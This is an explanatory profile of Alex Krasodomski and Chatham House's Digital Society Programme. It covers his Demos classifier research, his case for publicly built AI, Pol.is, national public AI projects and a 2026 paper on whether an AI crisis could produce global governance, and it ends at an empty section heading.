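# Alex Krasodomski, the Chatham House Digital Society Programme, and his writing on AI

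## From social media research at Demos to Chatham House

Alex Krasodomski is a technology policy researcher who directs the Digital Society Programme at Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. He writes about who builds and controls artificial intelligence, and what governments can do about it. His views get attention partly because Chatham House has good access to diplomats, ministers and companies, and partly because of his earlier career. Until 2022 he worked at Demos, another London think tank, in a research centre that used machine learning to study British politics online. He published there as Alex Krasodomski-Jones.

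A think tank researches public policy and tries to persuade people in power to act on the results, through publications, the press, meetings and evidence to parliamentary committees. Chatham House is best known for its meetings and for the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. In Chatham House (2022), Robin Niblett, its departing director, described its role as helping governments, business and civil society with serious challenges. Sir Simon Fraser, the chair of its council since 2024, ran the UK Diplomatic Service from 2010 to 2015, according to Chatham House (2024). Such connections give researchers access to policymakers, who may or may not take their advice.

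According to the podcast Futurized, Demos dates from 1993 and works across party lines. In *Signal and Noise*, Krasodomski-Jones (2017) and his Demos team tested software for sorting the messages that Members of Parliament (MPs) receive. They lent the prototype to four MPs and presented it at the 2016 Labour, Conservative and Scottish National Party (SNP) conferences.

### Training a classifier on tweets

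That software came out of the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM), which Demos ran with the University of Sussex to bring computer scientists and social scientists together. Krasodomski began there as a researcher on online extremism and digital politics, according to *Alex Krasodomski Jones*, an early speaker biography from POINT. By October 2019 he was the centre's director, a post the writer Jamie Bartlett had held earlier.

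Companies could already buy tools that measured what people said online about their products. In an interview with Martin Cooper for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, Krasodomski recalled that politicians found these tools useless because they did not know how accurate the data was, whose voices it represented or how the technology worked. CASM responded with Method52, a program that lets a researcher with no technical training build a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories.

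Wibberley, Reffin and Weir (2013), in *Language Technology for Agile Social Media Science*, described the procedure behind it. The analyst starts with a keyword search on Twitter, broad enough to catch most of the relevant posts and therefore full of irrelevant ones. The analyst then picks categories, such as "supportive" and "critical", and marks a first batch by hand. Krasodomski told Cooper that 100 tweets might be enough to begin. From that batch the software estimates how often each word occurs in each category, and it scores a new tweet for every category *c* like this:

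P(*c* | words) ∝ P(*c*) × P(word₁ | *c*) × P(word₂ | *c*) × …

For each category, the model multiplies the category's overall share of tweets by how typical each word in the tweet is of that category, then picks the category with the highest score. Statisticians call this a Naive Bayes model, "naive" because it treats every word as independent of the others.

The next step is active learning. The software selects the tweets for which the model's predictions are least certain and shows them to the analyst, who labels them and can also mark particular words as strong signals. The software then refits the model using the new labels and the model's own predictions for the unlabelled tweets. The cycle repeats until performance levels off on a "gold standard", a hand-labelled test set. Analysts can then chain classifiers together, so that the first discards irrelevant tweets and the next sorts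 what remains.

One benefit is that the analyst meets the hardest cases early and quickly finds out if the categories make no sense, which was often the case. In *Method51 for Mining Insight from Social Media Datasets*, Wibberley, Reffin and Weir (2014) reported on an earlier version of the program, which they and CASM had used to track European attitudes during the eurozone crisis. The sentiment classifiers scored from 0.1 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One cause was a Eurosceptic speech by the British prime minister. People who praised the speech were expressing a negative view of the EU, but a generic sentiment classifier would have classified them as positive. The Sussex team concluded that analysts had to study each burst of reaction separately.

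### What the Demos reports found

For *Signal and Noise*, the team collected every public tweet to or from an MP between 9 May and 18 August 2016, a period that included the EU referendum. This came to 11.4 million tweets from 891,000 accounts. The team then removed tweets that were not in English, came from abroad or linked to other websites, which left 3.7 million.

One classifier sorted these into "boos", "cheers" and neutral messages, with about 66 percent accuracy. Krasodomski attributed the errors to sarcasm and irony, and to the analysts' disagreements about many tweets. A second classifier looked for abuse. The team kept only the 478,000 tweets that contained a word from a list of offensive or judgemental terms, then trained the classifier to identify the abusive ones, which it did with 87 percent accuracy. It flagged 188,000 tweets, or 5 percent of the 3.7 million. Abuse peaked on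 24 June, the day of the referendum result, and again on 30 June, when Boris Johnson pulled out of the Conservative leadership race. Six MPs received one in every ten abusive tweets, while 34 received none.

The 5 percent figure is a fairly reliable count of what the team meant by abuse. An analyst who reread 150 of the flagged tweets judged only five to be errors. But abuse that avoided the listed words never reached the classifier, and the definition was contentious. When the team showed audiences five sample tweets, some people called all of them abusive and others none. Krasodomski advised using sentiment classifiers to measure the overall response, not to pick out individual messages. He also wanted any such tool's accuracy tested regularly and published.

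He argued that the existing platforms were not designed for politics, so technologists and MPs should go beyond better filters and build free, open-source tools for it. This main recommendation was an early form of the case he later made for publicly built AI.

Earlier the same year, in *Talking to Ourselves*, Krasodomski-Jones (2017) had studied echo chambers, online spaces where people mostly meet views they already hold. He analysed 2,000 Twitter users who openly supported the Conservatives, Labour, the SNP or the UK Independence Party (UKIP). According to Demos's press release, carried by WiredGov as *Online "echo chambers" most prominent at the political fringes* (2017), 74 percent of the users to whom Labour supporters replied were also Labour supporters; the Conservative figure was 61 percent. The effect was strongest among SNP and UKIP supporters. However, supporters of all four parties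 shared BBC stories, and Krasodomski called the picture "mixed".

A survey of 2,000 British adults points to a smaller problem. Elizabeth Dubois, one of its researchers, estimated that only about 8 percent of British adults online were at risk of being trapped in an echo chamber. The two results are compatible because they describe different people. The Demos study sampled users who publicly state their party, and its control group, who did not, showed much less interest in political news and politicians. The report is therefore good evidence about committed partisans on Twitter but weak evidence about the public.

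All this research relied on data that Twitter could stop sharing. Krasodomski told Cooper that Twitter was "unrepresentative" of the country, but that Demos used it because politicians argued there and the company was open with its data. By 2019 he was complaining that researchers could see less and less of what happened on the big platforms.

### Who decides what "good" looks like

He made the complaint on 29 October 2019 to the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies, whose *Corrected oral evidence* (2019) is the clearest record of the concerns he later brought to AI. When another witness spoke of technology's positive effects, he asked the peers to consider "who decides what 'good' looks like". He argued that Britain, and to some extent Europe, had spent ten years reacting to online harms while Beijing, Moscow and Silicon Valley put forward visions of what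 the internet should be. "As a result we have lost power," he said. Asked how Parliament could keep up, he said that education and civil society mattered but that "the power of the state is hugely important here", and called for regulators with more resources. He also said that what counts as transparency "is for us to decide", not Facebook, Google and Twitter.

Caroline Elsom of the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank, disagreed at the same session. She thought that technology was on the whole good for democracy, and that new duties to moderate and check content would burden small companies more than the large ones they were aimed at. That uneven burden is a problem for anyone who wants to curb big companies by regulation alone. Publicly provided alternatives avoid some of it because they add a competitor instead of a compliance cost.

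Krasodomski's "us" included more than the government. He described a forum for Aston Villa football fans where members had elected their own moderators and people respected the moderators' decisions. He contrasted it with the platforms' "top-down and almost authoritarian approach". On this view, legitimacy comes from the people who live under the rules. He also told the committee that "we have taken money from technology companies as part of our work", and that he would much prefer a neutral source of funding.

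He then led Demos's Good Web Project, which spent eighteen months on the question he had put to the peers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a partner based at the German Marshall Fund of the United States, held a workshop for the project in December 2020. Participants agreed that internet companies had taken over some of governments' responsibilities without the accompanying public accountability. *Good foundations*, one of the project's papers, examined a proposal from the Chinese company Huawei and another championed by Mozilla and Cloudflare for protocols, the technical rules by which computers exchange data, and argued that democracies should care who writes such rules.

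Another of the papers, the Good Web Project's *States, corporations, individuals and machines*, examines the balance of power between states, companies and citizens. It treats AI, together with "trustless" technology (systems designed to work without a trusted intermediary), as a fourth pressure on that balance. The fear was of "our lives governed by machine, not man".

Krasodomski's last report for Demos, *The Good Web Project* (Krasodomski-Jones, 2022), came out on 26 May 2022. In it, he argued that some critical democratic functions had ended up with non-democratic actors as the internet grew. Democracies need public space, private space, reliable information, free expression and protection for human rights, and he wanted digital versions of these under "public oversight or ownership". Oversight leaves the service with a company and gives the public some say over it. Ownership costs much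 more, because a public body has to pay for the service and run it well enough that people choose to use it.

### The Digital Society Programme

Krasodomski left Demos in June 2022. His Chatham House biography, *Alex Krasodomski*, gives his last position at Demos as research director, but a 2024 speaker biography from MIT Technology Review gives it as "interim research director". According to both, he also directed Demos's CASM centre, a post Elizabeth Seger later took over. He co-founded CASM Technology, which Chatham House describes as an AI start-up. The company is separate from the Demos centre.

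In 2024 he was a senior research associate at Chatham House. He worked on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity or payments that other services run on, and on how to sustain open-source software. On 2 October 2025 he introduced himself to an audience as director of the Digital Society Programme, so he was appointed at some point between those dates. By then the team had changed its name from the Digital Society Initiative.

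Chatham House's *Digital Society Programme* home page says that the rules for technology are lagging behind the technology itself and that private companies increasingly shape the global agenda. The programme aims to get "old and emergent centres of technology power" talking to each other through research and meetings where people can speak candidly. Its research areas include AI governance, digital public infrastructure, the role of industry, data governance and disinformation. The page lists no funders, so readers can't tell from it whether the concern about company money that Krasodomski raised in 2019 applies to his current job.

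The programme's staff include Isabella Wilkinson, a research fellow who studies the geopolitics of technology governance and previously worked in Chatham House's International Security Programme. Katja Bego's AI papers come from that separate team, which covers cybersecurity among other subjects. Krasodomski also relies on outside contributors. Those who wrote for a 2024 Chatham House essay collection included two Google directors, a machine-learning researcher specialising in African languages, and the Swiss ambassador who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI.

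The transcript of the October 2025 event (Chatham House, 2025) gives an idea of how he works. His guests were Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the AI company Cohere, and Simon Biggs, a researcher at Anthropic. He told the audience that the purpose was to work out "what the hell is going on". He raised both predictions of catastrophe and claims that current methods were reaching their limits, and he interrupted whenever a guest used jargon. He kept steering the conversation back to where Britain stood and to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

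Goldfarb-Tarrant placed the UK clearly in the world's top ten but was less sure it belonged in the top two or three. She doubted that a shortage of data centres at home would hold back British AI laboratories, which can rent computing power abroad, though it would hurt the economy. Biggs thought the country needed much more electricity and computing power. Like France, India and Canada, Britain is a middle power in AI, meaning that it has influence but does not lead development as the United States and China do. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025.

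## The case for publicly built AI

A month before the British government opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, Krasodomski (2023) called on governments to aim beyond safety and build some AI themselves. In *From risk to revolution*, he wrote that during the internet and social media booms, industry had deployed the technology and governments had tried to contain the fallout.

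His argument has four steps:

1. Some governments, chiefly that of the United States, used to lead in technology, but over several decades they lost the skills and outsourced the work.
2. Companies therefore make decisions that affect citizens, such as where the limits of speech and privacy lie, without any democratic mandate.
3. Regulation arrives late and often in poor shape, and it does not give governments back the ability to build anything.
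4. Governments should therefore design, build and buy AI for public purposes, together with their allies.

Krasodomski's evidence that governments have lost the capacity to build AI is a count from the AI Index, an annual Stanford University survey. Of the AI breakthroughs it recorded in 2022, industry produced 32, academia three and government none. The count shows who was building important systems that year, but not that governments could once have built them, or how much publicly funded research the companies drew on. He is more persuasive on the cause. Budget cycles are too slow for software that needs constant improvement, so departments outsource it. Skills and investment then leave the public sector, which makes the next project harder to do without a contractor.

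Krasodomski made his argument about the democratic mandate in response to a Foreign Affairs article, co-written by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, which proposed that AI companies join international negotiations as equals. He objected that wealth and technical skill do not make a company's decisions legitimate. He still thought governments should listen carefully to the companies, and he supported international rules on matters such as disclosing training data and preventing the use of AI to design pathogens.

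Governments could answer an illegitimate decision with a law, so the case for building AI themselves needs some benefit that only building can provide. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) suggested that an institution that builds and runs AI becomes a better regulator, because it gains practical experience that it cannot get from regulating at a distance. Krasodomski added that if public buyers insist on accuracy and transparency, they create a market for AI that people can trust. A tool that helps to decide asylum claims, for example, has to be far more accurate than one that recommends videos.

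He used Togo to show that governments can recover their skills. During the Covid pandemic, its digital minister, Cina Lawson, oversaw the building of a digital cash transfer programme from scratch in ten days, and it served a quarter of the population. This is good evidence that a small state can build a working digital service quickly, but weaker evidence that governments can build AI, because a payment system does not need thousands of specialised chips or have to keep up with a rival product that improves every few months.

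### What counts as public AI

Krasodomski used the term "public AI" without defining it. Vincent and colleagues defined it as AI models that anyone can use and that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a public service competing with private ones, a national agency like a health service, or something closer to a library. They referred readers to the Public AI Network, where Krasodomski has been a fellow.

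Other definitions are looser. *Policy 101*, by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, includes work by non-profit organisations and even utility-style regulation of private AI companies. *The Global Rise of Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Parek (2025), applies the term to government-led efforts to build computing, datasets or models, and sorts nine governments' policies into four approaches, including outsourcing.

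Definitions this wide could cover almost any government spending on AI. To deal with this, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, use a six-level scale based on how open a system is, what purpose it serves and who controls it. At the bottom are companies that release open-source components, as Meta did with its programming library PyTorch. Government-funded supercomputers are at level three. At the top are systems like Spain's Alia, which has public data, models and computing power.

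### Finding agreement with Pol.is

Krasodomski also claimed that AI could improve how democracies make decisions. He wrote that an Edwardian time traveller would find election day reassuringly familiar, and that British MPs still vote by walking through corridors. His main example of a better approach was vTaiwan, a platform where politicians, academics, civil society groups and citizens discuss legislation using tools including Pol.is.

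Pol.is works like a survey in which the respondents write the questions. Someone posts a short statement and the others click agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to it, so there are no threads to argue in. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The software reduces this table to a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which people differ most. People who voted alike end up close together on the map, and a clustering algorithm divides them into opinion groups.

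The software then looks for statements that every group supports. If *A* is the number of people in a group who agreed with a statement and *V* the number who voted on it, the statement's score is:

(A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2) × …

Each group has its own fraction. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with few votes from getting an extreme score. Suppose two large groups are the same size. A statement supported by 95 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other has 65 percent support overall and scores about 0.33. A statement with 60 percent support in both groups is less popular overall but scores 0.36, so it ranks higher. A large majority cannot push its favourite statement to the top if the minority dislikes it.

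According to Krasodomski, discussions on Pol.is led Taiwan to change its laws on subjects including the ride-hailing company Uber and the sharing of intimate images without consent. He also called experiments with AI in referendums and participatory budgets, "from Chile to Indonesia", enormously successful, but gave no figures. Shortly before, he had conceded that participatory budgets and digital democracy had struggled to catch on in most democracies, and that few had copied vTaiwan's methods.

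The Taiwanese cases show that the method can help produce legislation when a government is willing to listen. They provide little evidence of whether a whole population agrees, because Pol.is maps the opinions only of people who choose to take part. Krasodomski's team at Demos had the same problem with Twitter. The technique is also old and simple compared with the language models that prompted his essay, so we can infer little from its success about what those models would do for democracy.

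Later writers are more pessimistic about AI tools for democracy. *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, predicts that these tools will remove the practical and legal barriers that kept direct democracy in check, making it more volatile and eventually causing a crisis of legitimacy. Sætra's *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy* sees some hope, but its list of dangers includes opaque decisions and a shift of political power to private corporations. Both works make arguments without testing Pol.is. Sætra's concern about corporations is still awkward for Krasodomski, because if a government consults its citizens through a company's model, the company gains some of the influence he wanted to take away from it. His hopes for democracy therefore depend on his case for public AI.

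### The 2024 collection

In June 2024 Chatham House published *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nine essays that Krasodomski edited. He begins his introduction by claiming that technological power rarely follows national borders or existing rules. Institutions need time to adapt, so decisions in boardrooms often come before those in parliaments and carry more weight. Companies end up setting global standards on fundamental rights, whether they mean to or not.

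Krasodomski argues that who builds AI affects what it becomes. A fiercely competitive market will produce different systems from a monopoly, and universities will build different systems from armies. He therefore thinks governments should say what kind of world they want from AI, as well as which harms they want to prevent, and that collective human benefit should guide their negotiations. He says current governance is short of incentives, money, coordination and representation, and calls for new treaties and institutions.

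Without publicly built AI, Krasodomski expects two failures. One is a repeat of the past twenty years, in which access stayed very uneven and poorer countries had little say over the technology their citizens used. The other is a missed opportunity, because democracies have mostly gone back to writing rules, which may leave authoritarian states to develop the models for state-backed AI. This argument from international rivalry was largely missing from the 2023 essay. It also exposes a weakness in the case for public AI. A state can use the AI it builds to repress people, so public ownership helps citizens only where they can hold the state to account.

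Brandon Jackson's contribution proposes a British AI Corporation, modelled on the BBC and intended to be both public and independent. He starts from the public's lack of trust. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18 percent of British people trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and only 14 percent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. The corporation would have a charter committing it to fairness, honesty and creativity, and the public could hold it to that. It would pay museums, archives and similar institutions for training data instead of scraping it from the web. It would also compete for government contracts, so that the public owned the resulting software.

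After some initial funding, most of the corporation's income would come from people using its products. Jackson takes this idea from the early BBC, which received a share of the price of every radio set sold and so had to make programmes that people wanted to hear. He suggests starting with £250 million, which would cover only the salaries of 500 people paid an average of £100,000 a year for five years. The corporation would rely on preferential access to public supercomputers for its computing power.

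The BBC comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the early BBC had no licensed competitors in Britain, while Jackson's corporation would compete with some of the richest companies in the world. Since it would earn income from usage, it would also have an incentive to make the amusing and addictive products that its charter is supposed to rule out. Jackson would let it charge more for functions that reduce fairness, or switch them off, but it might lose revenue each time it did.

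### A CERN for AI

In the 2023 essay, Krasodomski suggested that countries could pool their AI capacity, following the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Elliot Jones examines that idea in Krasodomski's collection. CERN dates from 1954 and had 23 member states when Jones wrote. It gives physicists equipment that no single country could afford. Each member state has one vote on its council, which makes it hard for any one of them to take control.

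Jones mainly considers an AI safety research institute. It would need its own data centres, steady funding and privileged access to the leading companies' models. It could produce things that companies have little reason to supply, such as shared reliability tests and tools for auditing models. It would also give researchers somewhere to work outside the big laboratories, and open the field to people from countries with little computing power.

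Krasodomski sees many drawbacks to the institute. Big scientific projects tend to run late and over budget, although adding AI chips in stages is easier than building a particle accelerator. Some risks appear only when people put a model to a particular use, so laboratory tests would miss them. The institute would probably not have the most capable models, which might put off good researchers, and it would depend on companies for information they prefer to keep secret. Giving it copies of the companies' models could make theft or leaks more likely. The companies could also dominate it. Rivalry between the United States and China makes any new international body harder to set up than it was after the Second World War.

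Jones concludes that a CERN for AI is a credible option for part of the problem but could prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". He thinks the bodies that oversee civil aviation or nuclear energy may be better models. He only partly answers Krasodomski, who wanted countries to pool the capacity to build AI. An institute that built AI models would depend less on companies for access, but it would need far more computing power, and its members would have to agree on what to build.

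### What public projects have delivered

The main objection to all these plans is that states cannot match what companies spend on AI. Krasodomski raised it himself, and answered that Togo shows the size of a country "isn't everything" and that states can make up some of the difference by working together. Vincent and colleagues set a tougher test, arguing that a public system has to be competitive with private ones or people will ignore it, although even a mediocre one could train officials and help scientists.

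Switzerland has run the clearest trial so far. Its two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built a language model called Apertus with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. It came out on 2 September 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*). The developers, who call themselves the Swiss AI Initiative, have published the training data and code as well as the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages and released it in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They describe it as competitive with the top open models of the same size, a comparison that excludes the much larger systems that companies sell. Version 1.5, released in 2026, can reason step by step and accepts other inputs besides text.

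A year after the launch, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model had more than four million downloads and some real uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks made it less competitive. The uses are more informative than the download count, since many people who download a model never use it. According to the Swiss AI Initiative, the canton of Ticino has a version specially trained for in-house translation. In October 2026 the Swiss trade site persoenlich.com reported, in *Lia Rumantscha*, that Apertus had become much better at Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, with help from the Romansh language association's own translation system.

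A commercial developer has little reason to put effort into Romansh. Apertus therefore supports Krasodomski's claim that a modest public team can do valuable work, but not the stronger hope that one can replace the leading commercial models. It provides little evidence about pooling between countries, because all three institutions behind it are Swiss.

Britain has taken a different approach through its Sovereign AI Unit, set up in 2025. According to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the unit spent its first year allocating computing time, for instance to a University of Cambridge model for materials science, and put £8 million into a dataset for drug discovery. In April 2026 it became the UK Sovereign AI Fund, a venture capital fund of up to £500 million, twice what Jackson had asked for. The fund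 buys stakes in start-ups, typically for £1 million to £10 million, and offers them up to a million hours of processor time on public supercomputers. It says on its website that Britain "does not need to build every model" and can instead set the conditions under which people trust them.

In its early months, the fund made three investments and agreed to give six other companies computing time, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. In November 2026 it backed the chip designer Fractile, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Later that month it joined a $70 million funding round for Agon, which is building a "virtual battlefield" for training and testing military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026).

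These investments may be good industrial policy, but they are not public AI as Vincent and colleagues define it. The companies receive public money but remain private and need not offer the public anything. Other British projects come closer to that definition. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened in Bristol in July 2025, gives researchers and start-ups free computing time. DSIT reported that 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities were using Minute, a government-built tool that writes up meetings, and that another tool, Extract, turns old planning documents into usable data. Minute and Extract are the nearest British equivalents to Togo's payment system because small public teams built each of them for a specific job.

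They are also exceptions. The government's AI purchasing strategy of January 2026 "prioritises buying from the market". In August the Treasury announced a competition for AI start-ups to improve public services (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, HM Treasury, 2026). Krasodomski had also recommended public buying, but as a way to demand higher standards while the state rebuilt its own skills, which buying alone does not restore.

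Even a new public laboratory can depend on AI companies. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026), the government promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

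## Could a crisis produce global AI rules?

Global AI rules need agreement between governments, above all the United States and China. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding agreement is close to impossible at present and that it may take an AI crisis to change this. They want governments, companies and international bodies to prepare now, so that they can respond to a crisis with good rules instead of hasty ones. Krasodomski's co-authors were Rowan Wilkinson, Isabella Wilkinson and Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval, all of the Digital Society Programme. The Ford Foundation, an American charity outside the technology industry, supported the project.

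### Four barriers

Rivalry between the United States and China is one barrier to global AI rules. Both hope far more capable AI will give them an advantage nobody else can match. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from an international agreement. China will not let outsiders inspect its models' weights and training, so it is hard for others to check whether China is keeping its promises. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology and have become less keen on strict rules.

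International institutions are also weak. The UN has little power to compel states, and because it works by consensus, it tends to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept. The United States has withdrawn from several international bodies. The EU has passed an AI law, but few countries elsewhere have copied it.

The authors compare companies' spending with regulators' funding. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest data-centre operators would invest $527 billion in 2026. In 2023, Britain promised its new AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which the authors say is less than the major AI laboratories spend in a week. They also say that the EU's AI Act came with only €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, but they give no source for that figure, so it warrants caution.

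The comparison with data centres exaggerates the gap, because an institute can test models without owning the buildings that run them. It needs skilled staff, enough computing power for its tests and a legal right to see the models. The authors' more serious complaint is that governments lack all three.

The last barrier is the loss of shared facts. Trust in governments, media and scientists has fallen in many democracies. Companies also do most of the testing of AI and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Governments will struggle to agree on how to restrict a model if they disagree about what it can do.

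A crisis would affect these barriers differently. It could make rivals more willing to cooperate and persuade governments to spend more, but it can't create a competent institution overnight, and it may make disputes about facts worse. The paper emphasizes preparation so heavily mainly for this reason.

### Lessons from three crises

The authors borrow from political science the idea of a focusing event, a rare, highly visible shock that draws sustained attention to a problem and weakens resistance to new rules. The effect fades because attention moves on and the old interests regain their influence. One example is the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which led to international safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked.

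They then study three crises, chosen because they differed in the scale of the damage and the style of the response. They draw on published research and interviews with crisis experts.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the collapse of the American market for risky mortgages spread through the world's banks, and central banks and finance ministries responded with emergency lending, guarantees and bailouts. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for economic coordination. Governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and a new standard, Basel III, set tighter requirements for the capital that banks must hold. Regulators now score large banks on how much damage their failure could do, and a bank above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

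The authors think this worked because every major economy was suffering at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and the institutions that took charge already existed and could act fast. They also point out that poorer countries lost out. These countries had little say in the new rules, and richer ones largely imposed the results on them.

WannaCry was a much smaller crisis, which experts handled through informal networks. In May 2017 this ransomware, software that locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS) and cost the NHS £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Private security companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the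 early response, and an independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies.

The authors conclude that responses to narrow technical crises can be easier to coordinate, because politicians leave more to the experts. They admit that WannaCry produced few international rules, since no institution had the authority to make them, but say it helped clarify that states should not attack services such as hospitals. However, they also note that a UN group had already developed the relevant norms by 2015, so the attack can only have reinforced them.

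The authors use COVID-19 as an example of improvisation and failure. By official counts the pandemic killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet countries set their own restrictions and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce its advice. Its members later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but the authors find its key parts non-binding or missing.

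They attribute the failure to disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and how easily governments could blame each other. The WHO was decades old when the pandemic began, so the case also shows that an institution is of limited use if it has no power and its members don't trust it.

### An imagined market freeze

From these cases the authors derive four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

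- Framing: whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat that calls for an exceptional response.
- Legitimate authority: whether someone can take quick decisions that others accept.
- Ready channels: whether laws, forums and emergency procedures already exist to turn decisions into action.
- Aligned incentives: whether the important players have enough reason to keep the new rules once the emergency is over.

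One crisis the authors imagine is a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets. Suppose banks in New York, London and Shanghai use trading systems built on the same AI model, and an error in the model makes them all stop buying at once. This is close to the authors' ideal case, because the harm is obvious, hits every major power and falls in a sector with respected experts. Finance ministers could credibly describe it as a failure of the whole system. If the three cities used different models and only the American one failed, Beijing could blame Washington, and the dispute might resemble the one over COVID-19.

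Central banks would have the authority to calm the markets, but they know much less about AI models, and the institutes that understand the models mostly cannot give orders. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has already called for more testing of models, according to Ingham (2026) in *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*. The Financial Stability Board would provide a ready channel. The authors suggest extending its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, which would not need a new treaty.

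Everyone would want the markets to reopen, but once they had, the United States would have less reason to accept foreign checks on its AI companies, and China would still want to protect its models. The likely result would be international rules on how banks use AI, which would be valuable but would leave the models' developers largely alone. The financial crisis produced rules for finance because finance caused it, but the cause of this crisis would lie in the AI industry, which has no equivalent of the Basel standards.

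### What the authors recommend

To have channels ready, the authors want governments to draft treaties before they need them. The core obligations would be fixed, and the rest would be split into modules that negotiators could choose from to suit a particular crisis. Governments would also agree on "red lines", levels or types of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a set procedure, such as threat reporting. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases used in cooling. A draft had existed for years before governments were willing to adopt it.

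They also recommend emergency contacts between rival governments, like the hotline set up between Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis, and better ways for companies to warn governments. Others were already doing similar work. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), experts met privately to discuss enforceable red lines and the institutions that serious AI incidents would require.

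To establish legitimate authority, the authors want AI security institutes to have formal crisis duties alongside their research role, and the money to carry them out. Governments would hold the emergency powers. Under conditions defined in advance, they could demand data quickly and temporarily restrict how an AI system operates. Courts and the public would need to be able to scrutinise these powers, so that ministers could not use a crisis to escape democratic control.

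Governments would also need technical means of stopping an AI system, which the authors treat as almost a fifth factor. They ask developers to build in "kill switches", which shut a system down, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it is about to produce something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon. Teams of experts from allied countries, based in the existing network of AI security institutes, would help diagnose and contain the problem. The authors mention a "CERN for AI", which Krasodomski had suggested in 2023, but consider a formal international organisation something for the future.

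Under the remaining proposals, which deal with framing and incentives, countries would investigate incidents together and agree publicly on the cause, and officials would practise with simulated crises. Poorer states would get help building the capacity to take part in the negotiations. Middle powers could offer neutral places to meet, cast decisive votes and use their control over parts of the supply chain. This gives countries like Britain a role even if they never build a leading model.

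In his 2023 essay on public AI, Krasodomski wanted states to build AI. He and his co-authors now mainly want states to be able to inspect it and switch it off. This is cheaper and quicker than building AI, but it leaves the state dependent on private developers. A company's kill switch helps a government only if it works and the company will use it when told to.

### Weaknesses in the argument

Three crises picked by the authors cannot show how often a crisis leads to good rules. To estimate that, a researcher would need a list of comparable crises chosen without regard to outcome, including the many forgotten because nothing changed. The authors call their study a spotlight, not a "comprehensive crisis audit". They also include COVID-19, so their cases are not all successes, and they add that climate change has not produced commitments on the scale needed. They concede that crises "have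 not reliably produced good governance" and say only that crises frequently produce governance of some kind.

That claim is modest and probably right, but it is hard to use because the authors decline to say what good AI rules would contain. They count the response to the financial crisis as a success mainly because the reforms were large and lasted, though they acknowledge that people still dispute how well it worked.

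A harder problem is that preparation may stall for the same reason as the rules themselves. If the United States and China can't agree on a treaty, they may not agree on a draft either. The authors answer that a draft commits nobody and that governments can leave the most divisive questions, such as enforcement, until later. International bodies can write their own crisis procedures without a treaty, and allies can start without their rivals.

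The answer works well for hotlines, exercises and teams of allied experts, which are cheap and need few participants. It works less well for the treaty drafts. The authors say that governments must agree at the drafting stage on the main obligations and, in general terms, on compliance and enforcement. China and the United States disagree most on those questions. The Kigali example also offers only limited support, because the amendment added to the Montreal Protocol, an established treaty with working institutions, and governments adopted it without an emergency to force them. It is good evidence that a draft can save time once governments want an agreement, but it is little help in judging whether a disaster would make them want one.

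Relying on a crisis also assumes that it will be one the world can recover from. The authors accept that crises are undesirable and call their approach "explicitly second-best" to an agreement reached in advance. Most of their proposals would also help prevent a disaster or limit the damage, so governments have reason to adopt them even if they doubt that a crisis would produce global rules.

### The incidents of 2026

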